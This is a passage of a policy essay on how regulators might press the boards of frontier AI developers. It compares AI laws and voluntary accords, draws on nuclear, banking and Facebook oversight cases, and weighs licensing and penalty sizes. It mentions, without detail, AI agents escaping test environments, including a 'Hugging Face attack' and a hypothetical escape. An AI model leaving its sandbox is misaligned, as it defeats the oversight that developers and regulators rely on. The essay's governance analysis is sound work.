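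State law could make these promises enforceable. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer's published framework must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If OpenAI wrote into its framework that evaluators could report directly to the SSC, managers who blocked a report would put the company in breach. An attorney general could then seek a penalty, even though no law had required OpenAI to admit the evaluators.

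### The main instruments compared

| Instrument | What must the board do? | What does the regulator receive? | May it contact directors? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing specific | Documents and answers on request; access to models, up to the level that employees have | Yes, but the company chooses who answers | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible removal of the model from the EU market |
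| EU code of practice | Oversee systemic risk, unless another independent body does | Evidence that the company is following the code, through the act's powers | As under the act | No separate fine, but the Commission considers the code when it sets one under the act |
| California's SB 53 | Directors receive employees' safety reports every quarter | Incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, but directors need not reply | Up to $1 million per violation of the main publishing and reporting duties |
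| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing, unless the company's own framework gives it a task | Incident reports within 72 hours; regular summaries of risks from internal use; names of owners and contacts | Yes, but directors need not reply | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement |
| White House accord | An independent committee reviews compliance | Nothing that the accord requires | Yes, but directors need not reply | No stated penalty |
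| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Nothing that the pledges require | Nothing by right | Yes, but directors need not reply | No stated penalty, unless the company has put the pledge in a framework that state law enforces |

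## Has pressure on boards worked for bodies that could not withdraw a licence?

Directors sometimes act on what an outsider tells them even when they don't have to reply. In 1988 an industry body wrote to the board of an American electricity company, and in 2012 the governor of the Bank of England spoke to two directors of Barclays. The chief executives of both companies then lost their jobs. In 2019 a consumer-protection agency got Facebook to rebuild part of its board. None of these bodies could withdraw the company's licence. But in each case someone else could do the company serious harm, or the agency could sue, so it is hard to tell how much the outsiders' words achieved on their own.

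### The letter about Peach Bottom

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island earlier that year. Most of its directors are chief executives of those companies. A presidential inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It reported that INPO inspects every plant about once every two years, using teams that include staff borrowed from other companies. INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It has no legal power to close a plant, which belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

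In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that standards were slipping at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant in Pennsylvania. They told James Everett, the chief executive, and John Austin, the chief operating officer. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Everett in January 1986 that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low", visited Everett and Austin privately in April and wrote again in May. The NRC fined the company $200,000 that June, and the agency's most senior official also wrote to Everett. Everett also chaired the board, so a letter to the chairman reached only someone who already knew about the problems, as it would have at Blue Bell.

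The plant's problems continued despite these warnings, although the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room operators more professional. The engineers told the NRC what they had seen after failing to get managers to act on it. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, confirms that the agency shut both reactors on 31 March 1987 after checking reports that operators had slept on duty and left the control room unattended.

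The directors first appear in Pate's account five months after the shutdown, when a special committee of the board asked him to brief it. He told the committee that the managers' recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that their basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and any improvement was unlikely to last. Austin then went to Atlanta to rebut this, saying a consulting firm had found that the problems were confined to the plant. The next day the firm's president told Pate that the problems began at headquarters, and that he had told Everett and Austin so weeks before. In October, Everett asked INPO's inspectors, in effect, why they were bringing him all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

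Pate had to insist before managers let INPO see their internal interviews about the operators. The interviews described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

On 11 January 1988 Pate sent the committee's chairman, Robert Harrison, a twelve-page letter, addressed to a Philadelphia suburb instead of the company's headquarters. It listed 31 events, with supporting documents. Pate concluded that the company had removed operators and the plant's manager, while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He wanted the company to bring in enough outside managers to change it, because moving its existing managers into new posts would not. He asked for copies to go to every director, the plant's insurer, its co-owners and the head of the NRC.

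In the letter, Pate also criticised adding layers of oversight, a remedy that regulators like. Philadelphia Electric had answered its critics by adding monitors, advisers and review boards, and then more people to check that these were working. Pate thought some of these additions were necessary but that together they weakened the managers who were supposed to be in charge. An AI developer with an internal control team, outside auditors, embedded assessors and a board committee could have the same problem.

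Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and wrote in a covering note that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Two weeks later, another electricity company lent Philadelphia Electric an executive, Corbin McNeill, to run its nuclear operations. After a special board meeting on 7 March, Philadelphia Electric announced that it had elected a new president from outside the company and that Everett would retire in April (Philadelphia Electric Company, *PE Elects President and Top Nuclear Officer*, 1988).

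### How much did the letter explain?

By the time Pate wrote, the plant had been shut for nine months, and the NRC would not let it restart until satisfied that it was safe. At a public meeting in September, the NRC's commissioners had rejected the company's claim that the fault lay mainly with the plant. The company was already looking for a senior nuclear officer from outside. The board might have replaced Everett without hearing from INPO.

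Austin's note was also partly right. Pate acknowledged that his letter repeated the history he had given the committee in August and its chairman in December. Neither conversation had led to an executive losing his job.

The main change in January was that every director, the insurer and the regulator could now read the full record. Pate had marked the letter private and confidential, but it soon became public, and on 4 February the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) used it to demand public hearings from the NRC. Directors who kept Everett after that would have had to defend the decision to people who had seen the same documents. The letter probably hastened the departures and moved the blame from the operators to the executives, but the board was under pressure in the first place because the NRC had shut the plant.

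Other nuclear companies also had a reason to care, because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's first detailed history of how the industry changed after Three Mile Island, takes its title from this shared risk. The companies also shared an insurer, which had made access to INPO's reports a condition of Philadelphia Electric's cover. The National Commission later found that the insurer charged less for plants with top grades and would probably consider dropping a company that left INPO.

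Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives taking part personally and to frank criticism in private, and plays down federal authority and public embarrassment. That may well be how INPO works in an ordinary year. But at Peach Bottom, private criticism of the chief executive failed for more than two years, and he left only after the federal regulator shut the plant and considerable embarrassment followed.

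### Barclays in 2012

In June 2012 Barclays received a record $453 million fine for manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate based on what banks pay to borrow from one another. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) licensed and supervised Barclays. The Bank of England had no such role at the time, but was due to take over part of that work the following year (Bank of England, 2012).

The board had already received one warning. In April, Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, had written to Barclays' chairman, Marcus Agius, about the bank's habit of pushing its interpretation of the rules as far as it could. The letter came from the bank's licensing authority, yet Bob Diamond was still chief executive when the bank was fined.

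On 2 July Agius announced that he intended to resign. That day Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, summoned him and the deputy chairman, Michael Rake, and told them that regulators had lost confidence in Diamond. Central Banking's *Agius confirms BoE governor's intervention in Barclays* reports that Agius later told Parliament's Treasury Committee the message came in "no uncertain terms". Diamond resigned the next day. Agius then stayed for a while to find a successor and, according to City AM, told reporters he was "the obvious person" to do it.

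King and Turner both told Parliament that they had not demanded Diamond's resignation. Dawn reported that the committee concluded their intervention had still been decisive. The difference between the two accounts would have meant little to Agius, because he had just learned that the bank's chief executive no longer had the regulator's support, and a bank needs its regulator's cooperation every week.

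In Channel 4 News' *Mervyn King overstepped powers in Barclays scandal*, the committee's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, said that the FSA had a statutory power to tell Barclays that Diamond should go, but that King, as governor, did not. Tyrie thought it regrettable that King had got involved. King's message got most of its force from the FSA's powers, so the case is weak evidence that an official can influence a board without such powers.

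The case does suggest that the form of a warning matters. Turner's letter described a pattern of behaviour, which a board can discuss for months. King told two directors that one named person had lost the regulators' confidence, which they could act on overnight. But King spoke in July, days after a record fine and after the bank's chairman had offered to resign, and Turner's April letter might have had more effect if he had sent it then.

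Tyrie's complaint would apply more strongly to an AI official with no legal authority over a developer. If such an official privately told the developer's directors to replace their chief executive, the chief executive would have no procedure for challenging the judgment, and nobody would have to justify it. After the Barclays affair, the Treasury Committee wanted much stronger governance at the Bank of England, according to Out-Law News' *Treasury Committee suggests higher fines and criminal sanctions for LIBOR manipulation* (2012). The Bank replied that under the planned law, a board would ultimately decide whether senior bankers were suitable.

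### The Facebook order

The FTC doesn't license social networks, but it can sue companies that deceive their users. Facebook settled a privacy case with the agency in 2012. The government later accused it of breaking that settlement, and in July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) approved the deal the following April. According to a Department of Justice filing, the new terms last for twenty years.

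Facebook had to create a privacy committee of directors with no managers on it. A separate nominating committee, also independent, chooses the members. Removing a member without cause takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, which was more than Mark Zuckerberg controlled, according to the FTC's majority statement (2019). This threshold directly addresses the problem that a founder can replace directors who oppose him.

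The order also gives those directors an outside assessor they can question. The assessor reviews the company's privacy programme and meets the committee every quarter without management present, according to the FTC's fact sheet. The committee can dismiss the assessor only if the FTC agrees. The committee also approves the compliance officers who run the programme, and only it can remove them.

Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the agency, every quarter and every year, that the company is complying. Anyone who signs a false certificate can face civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC (2019). This gives a chief executive a personal reason to want to hear about compliance problems before he signs.

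Under these terms, the FTC arranged for the directors to hear regularly from an expert assessor who does not work for the managers. It left those discussions to them and did not require the directors to meet its own officials. For an agency with few staff, this may be better than holding its own private sessions with the directors, because the assessor will know much more about the company than an official who visits twice a year.

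Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement and published dissents, according to Mondaq's *FTC Unfriends Facebook*. The chairman defended it partly because it brought results sooner than a lawsuit would.

The evidence on whether it worked is thin. Facebook claimed "fundamental changes to our company" in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020), but it published this when the agreement took effect, while it was still setting up the committee. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully, and proposed tighter terms. It said the outside assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. Meta contested the proposal, and the FTC's case page (2025) lists motions from both sides in 2024.

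If the FTC's account is right, the assessor did the job and found real weaknesses. The public record contains little about how the committee responded, which is the important question for board engagement. The directors may have pressed managers hard every quarter, or they may have heard the findings and taken no action.

### When the directors replied and the plant got worse

Millstone, a nuclear plant in Connecticut, shows that a letter to every director can fail. On 3 June 1992 James Taylor, the NRC's executive director, wrote to each trustee of Northeast Utilities, which ran the plant and whose trustees served as its directors. He had reservations about the company's efforts to improve Millstone and asked for each trustee's personal support in putting things right.

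He got an excellent response by the standards of this subject. The trustees and one of their committees both discussed the letter on 23 June. The company had already increased its budget by nearly $10 million a year and added about 200 nuclear staff. It now authorised up to $30 million more a year and about 250 more people. The trustees asked managers for "full and timely information" so they could follow progress.

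But the reply came from William Ellis, who was both chairman and chief executive. Ellis (1992) assured the NRC that managers and trustees dealt with each other with "openness and candor". He may have believed this, but he was assessing the trustees' supervision of his own work.

The NRC was still discussing the improvement plan with the company nearly two years later. *Notes from February 23, 1994 Drop-In Visit* (Baker, 1994) records the NRC's chairman suggesting to Ellis's successor that it might be time to review the plan. By 1996 the plant was shut and under investigation, and the company's shares had lost more than a third of their value since January. Shareholders sued the trustees and officers for failing to manage the nuclear programme prudently. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Northeast Utilities Settles Nuclear Management* (1997) reports a settlement in which the trustees' and officers'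 insurers would pay the company $25 million.

The company eventually brought in managers from other utilities, including PECO Energy, as Philadelphia Electric was by then called. One of the managers told Nuclear Engineering International that the root cause of Millstone's problems was "ineffective leadership", which is close to what Pate had told Philadelphia Electric's directors.

Millstone is an imperfect comparison, since the NRC licensed the plant and could have closed it. In 1992 the agency also had to approve the company's takeover of another reactor, Seabrook, and attached conditions to keep Millstone's problems from spreading there. If anything, the NRC's power makes the failure more worrying for a regulator with less, because the trustees still relied on the chief executive's plan after a warning from the licensing authority. They were under less pressure than Philadelphia Electric's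 board, because the NRC had not yet closed their plant and they could hope that the extra money would be enough.

### Why the successes look better than they were

Pate's letter is public because the company filed it with a public agency, and King's conversation is known because Parliament held an inquiry. A letter that a chief executive persuaded his board to ignore would not normally become public. INPO keeps its grades private, so outsiders cannot count how many of its other warnings had no effect.

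Accounts of well-known cases also become exaggerated as people retell them. The National Commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut Peach Bottom, which would make INPO look far more powerful. In his letter, Pate attributes the shutdown to the reports of sleeping operators, though he had every reason to credit INPO if he could.

The same inquiry describes a failed voluntary programme that may resemble today's AI agreements more closely than Millstone does. Under it, the Securities and Exchange Commission began supervising the largest investment banks in 2004 but left much of the risk assessment to the banks. The programme did not stop firms such as Bear Stearns from underestimating how a fall in house prices would affect them. The agency's chairman ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". It shows how little a company may give up when it can leave whenever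 it likes, although the programme was not mainly an attempt to influence directors.

### Four conditions, and which of them AI developers share

| Case | Power behind the request | Peers with a stake | Could the board remove the chief executive? | Publicity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, 1988 | The NRC was keeping the plant shut | Other nuclear companies, co-owners and a shared insurer | Yes | The letter was public within weeks | The president and chief executive left |
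| Barclays, 2012 | The FSA had statutory power over senior bankers | No clear sign | Yes | A record fine and a parliamentary inquiry | The chief executive left the next day |
| Facebook, 2019 | The FTC could seek penalties in court | None | Not against his votes | Worldwide | A new committee and assessor; compliance in dispute |
| Millstone, 1992 | The NRC could shut the plant | Other nuclear companies | Yes, although he chaired it | No sign of much at the time | More money and staff, then a long shutdown |

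Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Legal power backed every request, including the one that failed. Facebook accepted new rules without sympathetic peers or a removable chief executive, but both chief executives who left had boards that could dismiss them.

The European Commission and state attorneys general have some power over AI developers. But no official has yet put a developer in the position of Philadelphia Electric, which lost money every month until the regulator was satisfied.

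The developers' interest in each other's safety is weaker than the nuclear companies' was. A disaster at one developer could bring strict rules for all, so they have some reason to care, and executives of several have signed the White House accord. But electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had their own territories, so they could lend a struggling neighbour a manager without losing customers to it. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers. The National Commission expected similar trouble in the oil industry, where companies worried about exposing trade secrets to competitors' inspectors and about breaking antitrust law. A shared insurer that charged careless developers more could provide some of the missing incentive.

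Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic have at least the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. At Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent Alphabet, founders with most of the votes could replace directors who tried to do so.

Publicity is the condition that AI developers meet most fully. The Hugging Face attack was news around the world, and any letter about the next escape would be widely read.

INPO also had technical knowledge, an advantage the table leaves out. It pays industry salaries, and its inspectors have run reactors. So when managers told Philadelphia Electric's directors that the trouble was confined to one plant, Pate could explain in detail why they were wrong. Few officials could yet rebut the head of research at an AI developer in that way. They could rely on outside experts, as the FTC did with Facebook's assessor.

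Meta's privacy committee already provides a structure for this, and terms extending the arrangement to AI testing would be fairly simple to draft. But the FTC secured the privacy arrangement because it had a strong legal claim that Facebook wanted to settle, and nobody has a comparable claim against Meta over AI testing.

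## Does engagement with boards need a licensing regime?

If developers needed a licence to train or release their most capable models, officials would have a say in every developer's testing. Directors would then have an obvious business reason to answer a regulator's letter. But a licence serves several purposes, and other laws can serve most of them, often with less risk of abuse.

### What a licence does

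A company that applies for a licence tells officials that it exists and that the law covers it, but a duty to register would achieve the same. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) includes registration of frontier models in the legal machinery that governments need to make and apply rules.

Under either system, someone has to decide which companies must sign up. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. They prefer this to a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024. A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan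 count only five to ten American companies working at the frontier, so officials would probably notice.

A licensing regime can also require a company to provide information in order to operate. *Frontier AI Regulation* explains that most people in the United States who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, assess their security and accept inspections. A disclosure statute can require the same documents, and the European Commission can already request a great deal of information. But if a company refuses, officials enforcing a disclosure statute seek a penalty while the company carries on, whereas a licensed company may have to stop operating until it answers.

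A disclosure rule can come close to a licence. Schuett and colleagues suggest that governments might require a developer to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before releasing the system. This is a disclosure rule if officials only have to receive the document, but it is effectively a licence if they have to accept it.

Bank supervisors can also use licensing to vet directors. An AI regulator with that power could reject a safety committee chair who had large investments in the company's suppliers. Other laws let regulators remove directors, at least after something has gone wrong. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of listed companies, although these directors don't need a licence. A statute could also require each developer to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to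 the board, one of the options Ball and Ramakrishnan list.

Vetting directors is probably the weakest reason to license AI developers. Few people agree on what a good director of an AI company needs to know, and a government would be very tempted to misuse a veto over who oversees OpenAI.

Finally, a licence lets officials stop the activity. Courts can do this too, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a narrower federal power, for use when an imminent threat goes beyond what current safety standards cover, subject to prompt review by a judge. But in a lawsuit the activity usually continues until officials have made their case, so a board that wants to resist can benefit from delay, whereas a company waiting for a licence loses money every day.

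Much depends on what the licence covers. *Frontier AI Regulation* compares a licence to release a model with the approval that a new drug needs. A release licence would not have covered the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The paper also considers licences for development, partly because thieves can steal a model, or companies can use it internally, before its release. Its closest precedent is the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before testing. A development licence of that kind would have covered OpenAI's tests, but it would also involve officials much more deeply in a company's research.

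### Who wants a licence?

Wills's ban on unsupervised development would cover activities such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors would start by collecting reports and sharing good safety practices between developers. They would delay releases or order changes only if serious risks emerged, and revoke licences only in extreme cases. The essay doesn't discuss directors specifically, but supervisors could observe internal meetings, presumably including the board's.

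*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, describes bank supervisors who meet people at every level of a bank, from the board down. It argues that the threat of punishment gives supervisors leverage in these meetings, and that without it they could become "mere well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure". Credit Suisse's failure suggests that the threat is not enough on its own.

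The campaign group ControlAI wants much stricter rules. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes separate licences for training large models, running large data centres and building applications on licensed models. If a developer's AI escaped its environment, the regulator could take away the developer's licence, delete the system and pursue the company criminally. The proposal would also ban AI systems from developing other AI systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the leading developers are already trying hard to build AI that can do this. The proposal does not mention directors, and a regulator with these powers might feel little need to persuade them.

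*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) is more cautious. It sets out options from voluntary certification, through an authority that can fine companies, to licences. It suggests that licences make sense only for the riskiest activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. The Hugging Face attack strengthens the evidence of possible large-scale harm, although it caused nothing on that scale. It is too early to say whether other approaches are inadequate, because regulators have only just begun to use their weaker powers.

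Ball and Ramakrishnan take neither side. Their company-based law could impose duties ranging from publishing information to the operating licences and constant inspection that nuclear plants face. They decline to choose among these, partly because they may disagree with each other.

Several American proposals would have the industry supervise itself under government oversight. They are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. Lawfare reports that Google proposed a similar body for AI in June 2026, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded version in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a plan for a body that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

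Most large developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates their work on risk. A separate Lawfare article points out that the forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Compulsory membership would matter most to a board, because if a developer had to belong in order to operate, expulsion would harm the developer as much as losing a licence. However, a body that its competitors help to fund would make the first decision on expulsion.

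In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes rewarding developers who volunteer for certification by government-authorised private bodies. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A certifier could make private meetings with independent directors a condition of certification. A board that refused would lose only the protection, so the plan would work best on companies that fear lawsuits.

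*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends two steps by developers, followed by legislation. A developer would first publish who inside the company can stop a launch and who can overrule them, which it could do next week without anyone's permission. It would then sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the right to halt certain actions, such as letting AI agents operate outside a test environment.

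Under their contract, a supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior person in the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The directors would know they were the last people who could settle the matter inside the company, which would give them a better reason to hold a special meeting than a letter with no stated next step.

The paper concedes that a contract will "hold the willing" but not the unwilling. A company facing a halt to years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad, so the paper expects lasting oversight to need licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions. Its precedent is the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank and expelled those that failed. The precedent supports starting with a contract, but those banks presumably needed the clearing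 house, whereas no AI developer yet depends on a body that could expel it. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

### The case against

The federal government currently rejects a licensing regime. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says the administration refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm Alston & Bird's note *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order also expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models.

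Koonin (2026) raises a more durable objection in *Regulating AI Development*, arguing that bank supervision works because banks cannot escape it. They need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found its supervisor intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its models for anyone to use.

Moving abroad would be harder than this suggests. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in eleven months, and a company can't easily abandon commitments of that size. A licensing law could also apply to companies abroad by covering anyone who sells to American customers, much as Europe's AI Act covers American developers. A developer could escape the law by publishing its model, since nobody can recall a model once it is published, but it would be giving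 away what it sells.

Licences can also protect the companies that already have them. A rich developer can afford a department to handle applications, while a start-up may run out of money waiting for an answer. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that regulation can increase incumbents' power and suggests subsidies for smaller firms. Several of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so a sceptic might suspect self-interest. A launch post for the paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warns that industry voices were prominent in the debate and had a clear conflict of interest. Its writer still expects some form of licensing to be necessary, together with competition rules and legal liability. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would spare start-ups at first, but they would face the full burden just as they began to challenge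 the leaders.

Delay is a more serious problem in AI than in most industries. If major releases come about every 110 days, a 90-day review would take up four-fifths of the time between them. A 30-day review would take up about a quarter, and officials could shorten the wait by starting before the developer had finished. Koonin worries more about China and other rivals, and describes regulation that slows Western developers but not others as "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

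Koonin opposes approval before release, but he wants developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body see them in confidence. He also sees merit in examiners who stay in continuous contact with a company and can require it to reduce risks. He would therefore accept much of what a regulator needs to engage with a board.

People who otherwise disagree about AI worry about political misuse of licensing. An official who can suspend a licence could threaten a company whose chatbot had embarrassed the government. Private meetings with directors would make this worse by letting the official deliver the threat without leaving a record. A regulator that can both suspend licences and meet directors privately should have to give its reasons for a suspension in writing and defend them promptly before a judge. Abuse is also possible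 without a licensing law. Lawfare describes Washington's recent approach to AI regulation as ad hoc, and officials who work that way have fewer published limits on what they can do.

An American licence would also face a constitutional challenge, because courts are hostile to laws that require official permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), judges on the Ninth Circuit held that the government could not make a mathematician get a licence before he put the source code of an encryption program online. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding. A developer could still use the argument to defend publishing a model's weights. It would be less persuasive against a licence for testing AI agents on private servers, because such testing looks more like operating dangerous machinery than publishing.

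### How large would a penalty have to be?

A board that responds only to penalties will do what a regulator wants only if complying costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Suppose a regulator wants a developer with yearly revenue of $40 billion to rebuild the isolated environments where it tests AI agents, which would cost $100 million. A $1 million fine would not persuade the board, even if it were certain. A fine of 3% of revenue, or $1.2 billion, would persuade the board if it thought the chance of being fined was above about 8% ($100 million divided by $1.2 billion). Suspending all the company's business for a month would cost it about $3.3 billion in revenue, so the board would comply if it thought the chance of suspension was above 3%.

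The answer depends heavily on the size of the request. Two other possible requests are for test records that would cost $200,000 to collect and for a launch delay that would cost $1 billion.

| Threat | Chance needed to get the records ($200,000) | Chance needed to get the rebuilding ($100 million) | Chance needed to get the delay ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | 20% | Never enough | Never enough |
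| Fine of 3% of revenue ($1.2 billion) | Under 0.1% | About 8% | About 83% |
| One-month suspension ($3.3 billion) | Under 0.1% | About 3% | About 30% |

Most of what a regulator asks of directors, such as meetings, board papers and logs, is easy to provide, and even a small fine might secure it if the regulator usually won in court. The regulator needs a threat as severe as a suspension only for demands that would seriously disrupt a company's plans.

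A small fine can also grow if the law applies it to each violation. At $1 million per violation and a 50% chance of losing in court, the court would have to find 200 violations before the expected fine matched the cost of the rebuilding. That is conceivable after a long series of escapes, but a board could reasonably take the risk.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real directors are not allowed to treat a fine as a price, because Delaware law gives them no discretion to break the law. Minutes recording that "the penalty is cheaper" would help any shareholder who sued them. A statute with a $1 million fine therefore constrains directors more than the table suggests, but a voluntary accord has no such effect. At OpenAI, the mission-only rule on safety adds to the pressure on directors.

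Bad publicity and private lawsuits give a company more reason to comply. If it refuses, customers might leave, researchers might resign, and someone harmed later could tell a jury that the company had ignored a warning. But lawsuits also make complying more expensive. The test records cost only $200,000 to collect, yet they might show that engineers had seen earlier escapes and done nothing. A company that expected the records to reach the people suing it could value keeping them secret at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the request would no longer be cheap to comply with.

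Fines also penalize the wrong people, because shareholders pay them while the directors who risked them keep their fees and usually their seats. Threatening to bar a director from the board of any listed company would cost the public nothing and might worry that director more than a billion-dollar fine on the company.

The largest omission is the regulator's reluctance to order a suspension. Hospitals and businesses that relied on the developer's models would lose them during a suspension, and their complaints would reach politicians within hours. Directors know this, and if they put the chance of a suspension at 1%, the expected loss is $33 million, too little to justify the rebuilding. A 10% chance of the $1.2 billion fine is an expected loss of $120 million, which is enough, so the weaker penalty works better if the regulator is more willing to use it.

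Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about Credit Suisse, whose supervisor used many of its powers but never the strongest. They also draw on the theory of responsive regulation, which holds that a warning has little effect when its recipients know that no order will follow.

A regulator can make a threat of suspension more believable by narrowing it. Suppose it could suspend only the company's tests of AI agents, which would cost the company $300 million a month. No hospital would lose service, so the directors might put the chance of suspension at 50%. The expected cost would then be $150 million a month, more than four times that of the threat to close the whole business.

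### One refused request, four legal bases

In the earlier example of an imaginary developer whose AI agent left its test environment on 3 March, the regulator asked the board's safety committee for the records of every test that had run without monitoring software. On 17 April the committee's chair refused, saying the records contained trade secrets. What happens next depends on the regulator's legal position.

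| Legal basis | What the regulator can do | What happens to the tests | Effect of delay on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Ask again, write to the other directors or publish the refusal | They continue | Helpful |
| Disclosure statute | Seek a fine or a court order, if the statute covers these records | They continue unless a judge stops them | Mostly helpful |
| Negotiated agreement | Sue to enforce it, if its wording covers these records | They continue unless the agreement includes a right to stop them | Helpful, unless the company needs the regulator's consent to something else |
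| Licence | Suspend permission for this kind of test | They stop unless a judge lifts the suspension | Costly |

Under the accord, the regulator's best option is probably to write to the other independent directors. They may not know that the chair has refused, and some may want to see the records themselves. If they support the chair, the regulator can publish the correspondence and hope that customers object.

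Under a disclosure statute, the first dispute may be over whether the law covers the records, because an escape that hurt nobody can fall outside the definition of a reportable incident. If the records are covered, the company's lawyers have to advise the board that refusing to hand them over is illegal, and most directors would then give way. A determined board could still fight, and the case might take a year, by which time the developer would have replaced the model.

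The strength of a negotiated agreement depends on its wording. A vague promise such as "timely information" might get the regulator nothing. If the company promised to hand over, within ten days, the complete logs of any test that an agent escapes from, a judge could order it to do so. A company will usually agree to such a clause only while it wants something from the regulator, so the drafting matters most before any agent has escaped, when the clause seems unnecessary.

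A licence gives the company a reason to hand over records quickly. If the regulator suspends these tests on 24 April, engineers have nothing to run and the next launch starts to fall behind schedule. The chief executive then wants the regulator to see the records, and the company will probably accept that officials can read them on its own computers without endangering trade secrets. The regulator gets a quicker answer, but not necessarily an honest one, because the company could leave out the worst logs and a regulator with few experts might not notice.

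A legislature could get much of this effect without licensing anyone. If a developer were more than ten days late in supplying records about a type of test that officials were legally entitled to see, a statute could require it to pause all tests of that type. No official would have to approve a test beforehand, and the developer could resume testing by sending the records. A judge could hear objections within days. The law would have to limit officials' requests to records of actual incidents, because otherwise an official could prolong a pause by repeatedly asking for more.

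A rule like that would not stop a board that hands over every record but continues tests that the records show to be dangerous. To stop those tests, a regulator would need the power to overrule the directors on safety. That is the power a licence is best at providing, but it is also the hardest to entrust to officials while nobody can reliably measure the danger.
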